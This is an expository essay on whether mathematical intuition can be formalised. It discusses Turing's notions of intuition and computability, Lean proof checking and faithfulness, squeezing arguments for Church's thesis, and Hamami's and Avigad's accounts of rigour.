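# Can Mathematical Intuition Be Formalised?

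## What counts as intuition, and what counts as a formal proof

Mathematical intuition is the capacity to judge that something in mathematics is true, or worth trying, without reasoning it out. Mathematicians use it all the time, such as when they accept a step in an argument as obvious, choose a definition because it seems right, believe unproved statements, or switch to an approach that looks more promising. Formalisation is the translation of mathematics into a language precise enough for a computer program to check every step. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued since the late nineteenth century about how much of intuition can be captured this way, and the question became practical when computers began to check proofs.

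In his Princeton doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), Alan Turing described intuition as making "spontaneous judgments" that do not come from conscious reasoning. He paired it with "ingenuity", the skill of arranging an argument so that its intuitive steps are hard to doubt. He noted that intuitive judgements are often but not always right, and that people can often check them another way. His example is that every whole number above 1 breaks up into primes in exactly one way, apart from their order, as 60 does into 2 × 2 × 3 × 5. Most people who have done some arithmetic accept this at sight. A detailed proof leads to the same result, but it also rests on intuitive judgements, though these are less open to criticism than the original one.

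On this account, a proof replaces one large intuitive judgement with several small ones. This helps because the large judgement can mislead. Suppose that only the even numbers existed, and call an even number "prime" if it is not the product of two even numbers. Then 2, 6, 10 and 30 are all prime, and 60 equals both 2 × 30 and 6 × 10. Unique factorisation therefore fails here, although it holds for the ordinary whole numbers. We can't detect this difference from a feeling that unique factorisation is obvious. We can detect it from the usual proof, which relies on division with remainder and so breaks down when only even numbers are available.

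### Four kinds of judgement

Turing declined to explain intuition any further, and other writers use the word for different things. Beccuti (2024), in *Gödel and Turing on Mathematical Intuition*, takes Turing to mean a primitive sense that a statement is true. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) uses the word for a vague sense of which directions in a proof are promising. A system could capture one of these and miss the other entirely, so it helps to distinguish and name four kinds of intuition.

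A step or an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) is *obvious* when we see that it is right without any further reason. For example, people accept without argument that every whole number has a next one, and that if a = b, then a + 1 = b + 1.

*Meaning* is a grasp of what a concept is about, often through pictures and examples. Mathematicians call a collection of moves a group if, roughly, one can combine any two of them and undo each one; the four rotations that bring a square back onto itself are an example. The number theorist Akshay Venkatesh works with groups constantly, but in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* he admits to not really knowing the axioms that define one. When a course calls for them, he imagines examples and counterexamples and writes down properties until the list separates the two. He gets a slightly different list each time. The published lists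 differ as well. Edward Huntington gave three axioms for a group in 1902 and four soon afterwards, Eliakim Moore gave five, and Leonard Dickson gave another four in 1905. Venkatesh's knowledge of groups is not any one of these lists. He also reports that he and his co-authors worked out much of the theory of certain geometric objects, "hyperspherical varieties", before they had the five axioms that now define them.

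A *hunch* is a belief, held more or less strongly, that an unproved statement is true or false. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Turing mentioned it in 1938, he added "if it is true", because no one had proved it. Until Andrew Wiles did so in the 1990s, people could still have hunches about it, which could grow stronger or weaker with new evidence. Mathematical writing has no settled way to record hunches. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues that it will increasingly need one, since AI systems can now guess the answers to very complex questions without anything resembling a formal proof.

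The last kind, *direction*, is a sense of which idea to try and which question matters. For example, suppose we want to know whether any whole numbers satisfy x² = 3y + 2. A number theorist will probably look at remainders on division by 3. The square of a multiple of 3 leaves remainder 0, the square of any other whole number leaves remainder 1, and the right-hand side always leaves 2, so there is no solution. Venkatesh describes this move from ordinary arithmetic to arithmetic modulo a prime as a reflex. The finished argument uses the number 3 but contains no explanation of why anyone would try it. Huntington made the related point that axioms determine the answer to a question but don't oblige anyone to ask it.

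### Rules that ignore meaning

A formal system has three parts. Its language specifies the symbols and which strings of them are formulas. Its axioms are formulas that one may write down at any time. Its rules of inference let one derive new formulas from earlier ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets one write "B" after writing "A" and "if A then B". The rule depends only on the shape of the formulas, not on what A and B are about. A formal proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule.

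Beccuti's simplest illustration is a proof that 7 + 5 = 12, which repeatedly applies the formula x + (y + 1) = (x + 1) + y. Since 5 is 4 + 1, the formula turns 7 + 5 into 8 + 4. Applying it again gives 9 + 3, then 10 + 2, then 11 + 1, which is 12. Someone who had never counted could check the proof by comparing patterns of symbols.

Mathematicians wanted proofs of this sort because intuition had led them to accept things that turned out to be false or contradictory. Venkatesh recalls the shocks of the late nineteenth century: geometries in which Euclid's postulate about parallel lines fails, functions that behaved as nobody expected, and paradoxes about infinite sets. Gottlob Frege, who published a formal language for logic in 1879, wanted "to prevent anything intuitive from penetrating here unnoticed" (quoted in the philosophical blog post *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics*, 2013). In 1882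 Moritz Pasch asked that proofs in geometry not appeal to figures or even, as Detlefsen explains in *Abstraction, Axiomatization and Rigor*, to the meanings of geometrical terms.

David Hilbert made the idea famous with his *Foundations of Geometry* (1899). He reportedly said that one must be able to replace "point, line, plane" with "table, chair, beer glass". If the theorems still follow from the axioms when the words refer to furniture, the proofs don't rely on unstated knowledge about points and lines. Henri Poincaré objected that Hilbert had ignored the psychological origin of the axioms, but he already imagined putting them into a "logical machine".

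In the early 1920s Hilbert widened the aim to all of mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes two tasks: to express mathematics in axiomatic form, and to prove that no derivation in the resulting system ends in a contradiction. Disregarding meaning helped with the second task too, because it turns a proof into a finite arrangement of signs that can itself be studied mathematically. Hilbert still thought intuition was necessary. Someone has to see that 11 followed by 111 gives the same string as 111 followed by 11, and he held that people grasp such facts immediately. He wanted to limit appeals to obviousness to the recognition of signs.

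Most logicians think Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems showed that the second task was impossible as Hilbert had framed it. The first task was more successful. Avigad (2023) notes in *Mathematics and the Formal Turn* that Gödel opened his 1931 paper by observing that existing systems already covered all the methods of proof then in use.

### One proof, written twice

An informal proof is an argument in the ordinary language and symbols that mathematicians write and read. For example, here is an informal proof that the square of an odd number is odd. An odd number is one more than an even number, so it has the form 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, and this is also one more than an even number.

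This short argument involves all four kinds of intuition. Someone who squares 3, 5 and 7 and gets 9, 25 and 49 has a hunch before any proof. The phrase "one more than an even number" expresses what "odd" means. Writing the number as 2k + 1, rather than arguing from last digits, is a choice of direction. Most readers pass over the algebra because it looks obvious.

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write formal proofs and a small core program checks them. Avigad dates the first of these to around 1970, and the most used in current mathematics is Lean. In Lean, with the help of its main mathematical library, the same proof looks like this:

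```lean
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  refine ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, ?_⟩
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first line is a definition: a natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on) is odd if there exists a k for which n = 2k + 1. The next line states the theorem, which takes a number n and an assumption h that n is odd, and concludes that n × n is odd. The remaining lines are commands, called tactics. `obtain` extracts from the assumption a particular k with n = 2k + 1. `refine` supplies 2k² + 2k as the number that will show n × n is odd, which leaves an equation to prove. `rw` replaces n with 2k + 1, and `ring` proves the equation using the ordinary laws of algebra. The informal version relied on the reader to find this last step obvious. The formal proof includes the expression 2k² + 2k but doesn't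 show how anyone found it.

Nobody has to trust the tactics. `ring` is a fairly complicated program and could contain mistakes, but it only helps to construct a complete formal proof, which the core program, the kernel, then checks. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel contains the minimum machinery that Lean's logic needs. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the division of labour as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes." Anyone who changed the offered number to 2k² + k would get an error message and no theorem.

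According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the kernel's acceptance of a proof establishes that its statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Lean's logic has three standard axioms. A user can list the axioms behind any theorem, which also exposes gaps filled with the placeholder `sorry`. For proofs that might be deliberately deceptive, the manual recommends a tool that compares the statement with a trusted version and can run several independently written kernels. Even then, Lean's logic must be sound, the checkers must not all share a bug, and a human must have written the statement correctly.

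The odd square shows how that last assumption can fail. Suppose somebody types `2 * k + 3` instead of `2 * k + 1` in the definition. The theorem remains provable, because (2k + 3)² = 2(2k² + 6k + 3) + 3, and the kernel accepts the proof once its numbers are adjusted. Every step is valid, but the definition is wrong because it no longer counts 1 as odd. Even the correct version involves a choice that the informal one left open. It uses `Nat`, which excludes negative numbers, so the theorem does not cover −3. Logicians and programmers call the match between a formal statement and the informal one behind it faithfulness, and the kernel cannot check it because it has no access to the informal statement.

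### Before and after rigour

Mathematicians usually combine these two styles of thinking. *Computational Math and Terence Tao's three stages of mathematics* (Daly, 2016) quotes career advice in which the mathematician Terence Tao describes how they come to do so. In the pre-rigorous stage, which generally lasts until the early undergraduate years, students learn from examples and loose notions, and think of calculus in terms of slopes and areas. In the rigorous stage, they learn to do the same things properly, using exact inequalities instead of talking about quantities getting closer. In the post-rigorous stage, which they ideally reach by the end of graduate study, they return to intuition, which their formal training has corrected.

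The argument that the square of an odd number is odd looks different at each stage. A beginner can draw n rows of n dots, with n odd. Pairing off the rows leaves one row over, and pairing off the dots in that row leaves one dot over, so the total is odd. A student midway through a first course on proof may distrust the drawing and accept only the algebra. An experienced mathematician sees that the drawing and the algebra are the same argument. With n = 2k + 1, the paired rows hold 2kn dots and the spare row holds 2k + 1, so n² = 2(kn + k) + 1, and kn + k is the 2k² + 2k in the Lean proof. Tao's older advice page, *On requests for career advice*, describes the ideal as a state in which every heuristic argument suggests its rigorous counterpart, and vice versa.

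Frege wanted to keep intuition out of proofs, whereas Tao thinks rigour should destroy bad intuition and sharpen good intuition. *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* similarly describes formalism as an outside aid that catches common mistakes and opposes the creative side, which proposes ideas. Tao's account is one practitioner's advice, not a study of how mathematicians develop, but if it is even roughly right, experts' intuition comes partly from formal work. It also helps explain why journal proofs are so sketchy, since they are written by and for people who expect to be able to fill in the rest.

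*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proof became dominant because it was the only scalable technology for checking an intuition. That fits some intuitions better than others, so we need to ask how each of the four kinds could be written down for a machine to check. Obviousness would become a list of axioms and rules, though any such list might be too short. Meaning would become a definition, and a machine can confirm that 1 and 7 satisfy it and that 4 does not, if somebody supplies those test cases. A hunch might become a number, with rules for keeping many such numbers consistent and for revising them. Direction is the hardest to pin down, because a machine can test a suggestion about what to try by trying it, but a failure may only mean that the machine stopped too soon. Patel's interview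 *Terence Tao* raises the need for a semi-formal language for the way scientists talk to each other, which would above all have to express hunches and directions.

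## Turing's model of a person calculating

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), by Alan Turing, gave calculation by rule a formal language, while hunches and a sense of direction still have no agreed one. It remains the strongest precedent for formalising something that people do with their minds. Turing wanted to answer Hilbert's Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem: is there a method for finding out whether any given formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") is provable? Someone who thinks there is such a method can prove it by producing one. Turing thought there was none, so he first had to define "method" in a way that covered every possible method.

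In 1936 "computer" meant a person who calculates. A function, such as the one that takes each whole number to its square, is effectively calculable if such a person could work out any of its values by following fixed rules with paper and pencil, without using insight. The definition assumes that the person never makes a mistake or runs out of time or paper. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that the effectively calculable functions are exactly those that a Turing machine can compute. It also bears the name of Alonzo Church, the Princeton logician who had proposed an equivalent definition slightly earlier.

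### A person with squared paper

Turing conceded that any argument for his definition would ultimately have to appeal to intuition, which he called "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He gave three kinds in section 9 of the paper: a direct appeal to intuition; a proof that two definitions agree, in case readers find the new one more natural; and examples of large classes of numbers that his machines can compute. These numbers include π, e and every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

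Turing's direct appeal to intuition starts with a person writing symbols in the squares of a child's arithmetic book. The page's two dimensions sometimes help with sums, but Turing expected readers to agree that calculation doesn't require them. He therefore put the squares in a single row, a tape, and then set limits on what the person can take in and do at any one moment.

The number of different symbols has to be finite, because with infinitely many, some would differ by arbitrarily little. In a footnote, Turing treats a symbol as a patch of ink inside a unit square and measures the distance between two symbols by the work needed to move ink to turn one into the other. Any infinite collection of patches then contains pairs that are arbitrarily close together, so no reader could tell them all apart. The limit barely restricts the person calculating, who can use a string of symbols, such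 as 17, in place of a single new one.

Turing also set a limit, B, on the number of squares the person can observe at once. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Each newly observed square must also lie within a fixed distance L of one that the person has just observed. People can go straight to a labelled place, such as a numbered theorem, if they can recognise the label at a glance. Turing noted that this works while the numbers stay below about 1000, but a reader looking for "Theorem 157767733443477" would have to compare the digits one by one, perhaps ticking them off in pencil, so the search takes many small steps.

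The person's next act depends on the symbols in view and on their state of mind, such as remembering to carry a one. Turing's boldest limit was to suppose that only finitely many such states matter. He argued, as he had for symbols, that if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. Someone who needs a more complicated state can write more on the tape instead.

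Turing then split the work into operations too simple to divide further. In each operation, the person changes at most one symbol or shifts attention to a nearby square, and may enter a new state of mind. The current state of mind and the observed symbols determine the next operation. Since there are finitely many states and symbols, a finite table can list every case, and a machine can follow the table.

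*“Surveyability” in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* (2023) reads these limits as conditions for calculation to be something that people share, though they can look like amateur psychology. Hardly anyone can tell ten strokes in a row from eleven without counting. If calculation depended on such judgements, two people could do the same sum and never settle who was right. On this reading, Turing described what a procedure must be like if everyone who follows it is to agree on the result, and he didn't need a theory of the mind to do so.

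### A table for adding one

Here is a table for adding 1 to a number written in decimal, with one digit in each square. The person or machine starts at the leftmost digit in the state "seek".

| State | Symbol seen | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | any digit | the same digit | right | seek |
| seek | blank | nothing | left | carry |
| carry | 9 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 to 8 | the next digit up | none | stop |
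| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

To add 1 to 299, the machine passes over the three digits, reaches the blank square after them, and steps back in the state "carry". Moving left, it changes each 9 to 0, then changes the 2 to 3 and stops, after seven operations. With 99, it is still carrying when it passes the leftmost digit, so it writes a 1 on the blank square there, leaving 100. The table would have 22 lines if each digit had its own, and it works unchanged on a number with a million digits. The state "carry" corresponds to a child remembering to carry the one. Turing's own first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. He was interested in the digits of infinite decimals, so he wanted machines that never stop.

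Turing offered a way to remove "states of mind" from his model, since a reader might object to their use in mathematics. Suppose that the person takes a break after every step, forgets the sum, and relies on a written note to continue. Once the last 9 of 299 has become 0, the tape reads 290, and the note might consist of the table and the words "carrying; next, the middle square". A stranger could finish the sum from the tape and the note. The note replaces the state of mind, and together with the tape it forms a single string of symbols. Turing assumed that a logical formula can express how each such string depends on the one before it, and a machine can then write out the strings in turn.

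Turing compared his definition with one based on formal proof. He described a machine that lists every provable formula of first-order logic by working through all possible proofs in order. If the axioms added to the logic define a sequence of 0s and 1s, then for each n the machine will eventually reach a formula that gives the nth digit, so it can print the sequence. Conversely, suitable axioms can describe any of his machines. Following a machine's table and deducing from axioms therefore yield the same sequences.

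Using this definition, Turing proved that no machine can decide which formulas are provable. This answers Hilbert's question only if the definition is general enough. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* points out, some more powerful kind of method might have solved the problem.

### What convinced Gödel

By 1936 Turing's definition had rivals. Church had used the lambda calculus, a notation for building functions, and Gödel had defined the "general recursive" functions, which are computed from systems of equations. Both definitions turned out to give the same functions as Turing's. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church’s Thesis*, regard this agreement as weak evidence, because several definitions can leave out the same thing. The logician Georg Kreisel asked, "What excludes the case of a systematic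 error?" A similar error had occurred in the 1920s, when people for a time took the calculable functions to be the primitive recursive ones, which can be computed using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann produced a function that a person can calculate by rule but that is not primitive recursive.

Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing’s machines*, traces how Gödel's reasons for accepting Turing's definition of mechanical computability changed. In a lecture draft from the late 1930s, Gödel wrote that Turing had established the correct definition "beyond any doubt", relying on the theorem that Turing's machines and Gödel's own equations give the same functions. By the 1960s he was crediting Turing's analysis of what a mechanical procedure is. Sieg explains that this analysis has an advantage because Turing examined steps more basic than those of arithmetic.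 A step in Gödel's system replaces one expression with an equal one, and since the expressions can be of any length, a person may not be able to take in the step at once. Turing analysed the handling of single symbols, where limits on eyesight and memory apply directly.

Gödel had proved his incompleteness theorems in 1931 for one system and others like it, but he couldn't state them for every formal system without an exact definition of a formal system. Kennedy (2013), in *Formalism Freeness*, quotes a 1963 note in which Gödel credited Turing's work with providing a "precise and unquestionably adequate definition" of a formal system as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas. In a 1946 lecture he called Turing's definition of computability the first "absolute" definition of a notion concerning knowledge, meaning one that doesn't depend on the formal system used.

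### Squeezing an informal notion between two exact ones

Gödel's confidence isn't a proof, and many logicians think no proof is possible, because theorems relate exact notions to each other and "effectively calculable" isn't exact. Smith (2010) replies in *Squeezing arguments* that mathematicians already prove things about effective calculability. For example, textbooks present it as a theorem that some calculable functions are not primitive recursive, and nobody objects.

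Kreisel showed in 1967 how to prove something stronger. Suppose an informal notion lies between two exact ones: whatever meets the stricter condition falls under the notion, and whatever falls under the notion meets the looser condition. Any man over seven feet is tall, for example, and any tall man is over five feet, but that leaves doubt about the men in between. If somebody proves that everything meeting the looser condition also meets the stricter one, then all three notions cover exactly the same cases.

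Kreisel applied this to logical validity. Informally, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, however one reinterprets its non-logical words. This definition doesn't specify which collections of things the words may refer to, and some collections in set theory are enormous. If the standard rules of logic prove an argument in a first-order language, the argument is valid, because each rule preserves truth. If it is valid, it has no counterexample among the whole numbers. For example, "some A are B, so all A are B" is not valid, because one can read A as "whole number" and B as "even". And if a first-order argument has no counterexample among the whole numbers, the rules prove it, by a corollary of Gödel's completeness theorem. So a first-order argument is valid exactly when the rules prove it, even if its words may refer to the enormous collections. However,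 according to *From foundations to applications* (2026), anyone who accepts Kreisel's premises must also accept that there are non-computable sets, meaning sets of numbers whose membership no Turing machine can decide.

Smith stresses that Kreisel starts from a partly refined notion of validity, truth under every reinterpretation, rather than from people's raw intuitions, which are a jumble. People can feel pulled either way about whether "the cup contains some water, so it contains some H₂O" is valid, or whether a contradiction implies everything, including things unrelated to it. The refined notion excludes the inference about water, since "water" can be reinterpreted, and lets a contradiction imply anything. Surprisingly, it turns out to have an exact boundary, even though it is still vague about which collections count.

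In a companion paper, *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Smith does the same for calculation. The strict condition is that a Turing machine computes the function, since a person can then calculate it by following the machine's table. The loose condition has to be broad enough to cover any rule-governed calculation that a person with limited abilities could do. Smith thinks Turing's tape is too restrictive for this, because people doing sums add fresh sheets of paper and throw old ones away. He instead uses conditions that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii devised in the 1950s. The workspace may be any finite network of cells in which each cell has a limited number of neighbours. In one step the person may replace a patch of the network with a different patch, connected up differently, and then move to another patch nearby. The size of the patch and the length of the move must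 have limits that stay the same throughout the procedure, but those limits may be as large as one likes.

Even the loose conditions add no new functions. Everything in the network is finite, so one can code each stage of the work as a whole number and get from one code to the next by simple arithmetic, which a Turing machine can do. The strict and loose conditions therefore pick out the same functions, and Smith concludes that this argument deserves to be called a proof as much as many textbook arguments do.

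*Partial functions and Church's Thesis* (Logic Matters, 2026) reports that Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley dispute even the easy half for partial functions, which have no value for some inputs. Their objection does not apply to Smith's argument because he considers only functions with a value for every input.

### What the proofs take for granted

Dershowitz and Gurevich wanted to derive the Church–Turing thesis from axioms, as Gödel had reportedly suggested. They saw two weak points in Turing's own reasoning. It is debatable that only finitely many states of mind matter, and it isn't certain that a string of symbols can stand in for every arrangement of data that a calculation might use. They proposed four postulates in its place:

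- An algorithm determines a sequence of states for each input.
- Each state is a mathematical structure of any kind, such as a list, a grid or a network, and renaming its elements makes no difference.
- A fixed, finite description governs the step from one state to the next, so each step examines only a limited part of the state.
- At the start, only undeniably computable operations are available. This excludes, for instance, an operation that reports on request whether any given equation has a solution.

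Dershowitz and Gurevich proved from their postulates that an algorithm on whole numbers can compute only what a Turing machine can. Anyone who believes that some calculable function is beyond the reach of Turing machines must therefore reject at least one of the postulates, which makes the disagreement more precise but doesn't end it. Dershowitz and Gurevich explicitly leave aside what the human mind can compute. Their postulates also cover only traditional algorithms that proceed one step at a time, and *Means-fit effectivity* (2020) describes the general notion of an algorithm as still evolving, perhaps for ever.

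Saul Kripke gave another argument for the Church–Turing thesis, which *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) compares with Turing's. He treated a calculation as a kind of deduction. If first-order logic can express every informal deduction, then a Turing machine that searches through first-order proofs can reproduce every calculation. The thesis follows, but from an assumption that is just as informal and covers far more.

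Tim Chow made the general point about squeezing in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a 2016 thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. He argued that the theorem in the middle is mathematics, but somebody first has to agree that the informal notion lies between the two exact ones, and that agreement isn't mathematics. Kennedy, in *Gödel’s Turing*, calls this the problem of faithfulness. It concerns how people judge whether an exact concept is an adequate replacement for an intuitive one, and what they lose by replacing it. Kennedy considers the problem philosophical because no proof can establish that a definition fits.

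Rescorla (2007), in *Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the Church–Turing thesis but argues that using Turing's work to analyse computability is circular. Turing machines operate on strings, so we need a notation that specifies which string stands for which number. A perverse notation could add a mark to the numeral for n whenever the nth Turing machine eventually stops. No Turing machine can work out in general which machines stop, but with this notation it would only have to look for the mark. To exclude such notations, we must require that people can calculate which numeral stands for which number, and this requirement uses the notion we were trying to analyse.

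There may also have been no single concept for Turing's definition to match. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro has argued that the informal idea of computability had no sharp boundary before the 1930s, and that the logicians' work gave it one. Smith holds a similar view of the unrefined idea, because "can be computed" leaves open who does the computing, under which physical laws, and whether the time it takes matters. If so, Turing partly decided what "computable" would mean, though not arbitrarily. Church, who had his own definition to defend, conceded that Turing's made the match with the ordinary notion immediately evident. But people who learned the idea from Turing can't reliably judge what it meant before him. The best-supported claim is therefore Smith's, that once people have settled on finite, step-by-step work without insight, the boundary is fixed, even though they haven't drawn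 it themselves.

### Minds that keep developing

Gödel came to think that Turing had made a mistake about the mind. In a 1972 note, which Sieg quotes, he objected that the mind "in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". He argued that people understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and keep acquiring new ones. The number of a person's distinguishable states of mind may be finite at each moment, he wrote, but it could grow without limit during a procedure. He suggested this might happen in the search for stronger and stronger axioms about infinite sets, but admitted that nobody could yet describe that search as a definite procedure.

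Sieg replies that Turing never claimed the mind can do only mechanical things. Turing was describing a person carrying out a fixed procedure, which shouldn't change the person's understanding. If someone adding 1 to 299 had an insight halfway through and altered the rules, they would no longer be doing that calculation. Gödel's objection therefore doesn't refute the Church–Turing thesis, but it raises the question of what people could compute if they were allowed to learn.

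Kreisel called this human-effective computability, and Antonutti Marfori and Horsten try to make it precise in *Human-Effective Computability*. Roughly, a function f is computable in this sense if, for every input m, an idealised community of mathematicians could find a number n and prove that f(m) = n by any means, inside or outside a given formal system. The community never makes mistakes or forgets and has unlimited time, but at each moment it knows only finitely many basic principles. The question is whether it could compute a function that no Turing machine can.

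The answer depends on the definition. Suppose that the community discovers a new axiom every year that its earlier axioms don't imply, and that these discoveries follow no system. It might then settle, one by one, whether each Turing machine eventually stops, although no single rule would produce all the answers. Antonutti Marfori and Horsten see no way of ruling this out. They prefer a stricter definition, on which the community must also be able to prove that it can find an answer for every input. They test it in models where the community keeps extending its axioms by adding that the earlier ones are reliable. Under the stricter definition, the community in these models can compute only what a Turing machine can. It must give its general proof at some particular stage, from axioms that a machine can list, and those axioms already suffice to prove the right answer for each input. A machine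 could therefore find each answer by searching through their consequences. In these models, Gödel's developing mind can outdo every Turing machine only by solving a problem that it could never prove it would solve for every input.

### From calculation to intuition

Turing's success invites a bolder inference, and Gödel drew a version of it. According to Sieg, the definition of computability encouraged him to look for equally absolute definitions of provability and definability. Kennedy (2021), in *Semantic content, the Incompleteness Theorems, and Gödel’s reception of Turing’s model*, traces his programme of seeking axioms for very large infinite sets back to this "transfer". *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book, approaches the matter from the other side. It treats the extent to which cognition is computable as an open question, and finds no logical reason to expect a barrier, since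 nobody has given a generally accepted proof that any part of cognition is not computable. A version of the inference for mathematical intuition, reconstructed from these, would run like this:

1. Calculating by rule is something people do with their minds, and they did it before anyone had an exact definition of it.
2. Turing machines provide an exact definition that matches what people can calculate by rule.
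3. So an informal mental process can have an exact formal counterpart.
4. Mathematical intuition is also an informal mental process.
5. So mathematical intuition can have an exact formal counterpart.

The argument works through step 3 if the Church–Turing thesis is true, and this refutes the view that informal mental processes by nature cannot be treated exactly. Step 5 doesn't follow, because one informal process may have a formal counterpart while another has none. To repair the argument, we would have to add that intuition resembles calculation in the respects that made Turing's analysis possible.

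Effective calculability excludes insight by definition, so Turing modelled only the part of human work that needs no insight. Sieg notes in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* that Turing himself thought people need non-mechanical steps of intuition to go beyond a given formal theory. Turing's argument requires that a person who stops work can always leave a note telling a stranger everything needed to finish it. Someone who leaves a sum half finished can do this, but the search for a proof does not meet the requirement. Someone halfway through the search can leave a note such as "try remainders on division by 3", and the stranger may well succeed with it. If the idea fails, though, the stranger is stuck, because the note does not pass on the ability to have the next idea.

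The Church–Turing thesis also matches people and machines by their results. Most adults see at once that 299 + 1 is 300, whereas the table takes seven operations, but the thesis counts the two as equivalent because the answers agree. Kreisel thought that Turing had established more, namely that every rule-governed procedure corresponds to a particular program that works in the same way. Even that correspondence doesn't cover what calculating is like for the person doing it. Judged by results, a system would formalise a mathematician's hunches if its own were right equally often, even if it didn't explain how the mathematician came by them. The failure of the argument from Turing's model doesn't show that such a system is impossible.

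Turing did not make this argument himself. About ten years after his dissertation, he wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, which Sieg discusses and which distinguishes discipline from initiative. Turing had obtained discipline from the universal machine, a single machine that can follow any other machine's table, and he called whatever else intelligence requires initiative. He thought that discovering what initiative consists of in people and trying to copy it in machines was a separate task, and he expected to make progress mainly by experiment.

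## The view that every sound informal proof can be made formal

Checking a proof is more like calculating than finding one is, because the reader has a complete text and only has to decide whether each step follows. Many mathematicians and logicians believe that a reader could always, in principle, do this work by following rules in the way Turing described. They hold the formalisability thesis, that a proof is rigorous only if someone could routinely turn it into a formal proof. If they are right, checking never strictly requires a sense of obviousness, because a chain of mechanical steps could replace each step that a reader accepts at sight.

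In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami calls this the standard view and traces it to Saunders Mac Lane, whose 1934 dissertation was on abbreviated proofs, and to Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians. Neither expected mathematicians to write formal proofs. Mac Lane described a published proof as a sketch with enough detail for a "routine translation" into a formal one. Bourbaki thought mathematicians stop adding detail once they know from experience that the rest "would be no more than an exercise of patience".

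### What "routine" means

Hamami makes the thesis precise by modelling how a reader checks a proof. In the usual proof that √2 is not a fraction, we assume that √2 = a/b in lowest terms, so a² = 2b². Then a² is even, so a is even, say a = 2c. This gives b² = 2c², so b is even too, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms.

A beginner may get stuck on the step from "a² is even" to "a is even", which holds because odd numbers have odd squares. After working this out once, the student can treat "X² is even, so X is even" as a rule and apply it immediately. In Hamami's model, students begin with a few axioms and the basic rules of logic, and whenever they prove something they may add its pattern to their stock of rules. A step is obvious to an experienced reader when it matches a rule in that stock.

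Translating an informal proof into a formal one reverses this training. The translator first fills gaps until every step matches a rule that a trained reader has learned. They then replace each rule with the argument that originally justified it, repeating this until only axioms and basic logic remain. The process must end because the reader learned each rule from earlier ones. Finally, the translator rewrites those axioms and basic steps in a particular formal system, a task that proof assistants can already help with.

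Hamami takes "routine" to mean algorithmic rather than easy. The logician John Alan Robinson had objected that formalising a proof usually takes considerable ingenuity. Hamami replies that a mechanical procedure can still be very hard for a person to carry out. This reply works for the later stages of translation, but filling the gaps means searching for missing arguments. Hamami assumes that readers do this by shared algorithmic methods, and that is much less certain than the claim that they use such methods for long division.

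Hamami also offers an argument that doesn't depend on the model. In it, a mathematician who has judged a proof to be rigorous must defend it against a colleague who keeps asking "How do you know?", using only what they knew when they made the judgement. If they judged properly, they should be able to answer every question until only axioms and basic logic are left, and their answers then add up to an almost formal proof. Hamami concludes that an algorithm could do the same for any rigorous proof, assuming that mathematicians cannot compute more than Turing machines can. Gödel doubted something close to that assumption. But we can conclude that each rigorous proof has a formal counterpart without assuming this, since a finite list of answers is enough. We do need to assume that judging a proof properly always involves having such answers, and Hamami admits that the account of how mathematicians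 judge proofs is an empirical claim that needs more evidence.

### Hundreds of steps without a slip

Even if every sound proof has a formal counterpart, it is puzzling how a reader could know that a particular proof has one. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, points out that a formal proof of even a simple fact about numbers can take thousands of steps in set theory, and that a single bad step invalidates it. If a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging all of them correctly is about 37% for 100 steps and under 2% for 400. An informal proof gives the reader less information than a formal one, so it seems even harder to judge reliably.

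Avigad answers that good mathematical writing reduces what readers need to take in, for instance by using analogies, so that they don't have to check a long string of separate steps. For example, unique factorisation also holds for the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Someone who knows the proof for ordinary whole numbers can concentrate on where the two cases might differ, above all on whether division with remainder still works.

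Authors also make mistakes easy to notice. Avigad recalls a talk in which Jon Borwein showed a computer's answer to a long sum. Every term was zero or more, but the answer was negative, and Borwein counted this in the program's favour because nobody would believe such an answer. Similarly, stating a lemma as generally as possible gives readers more chances to find a counterexample. It also helps to establish a result in several independent ways. If three ways each have a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64.

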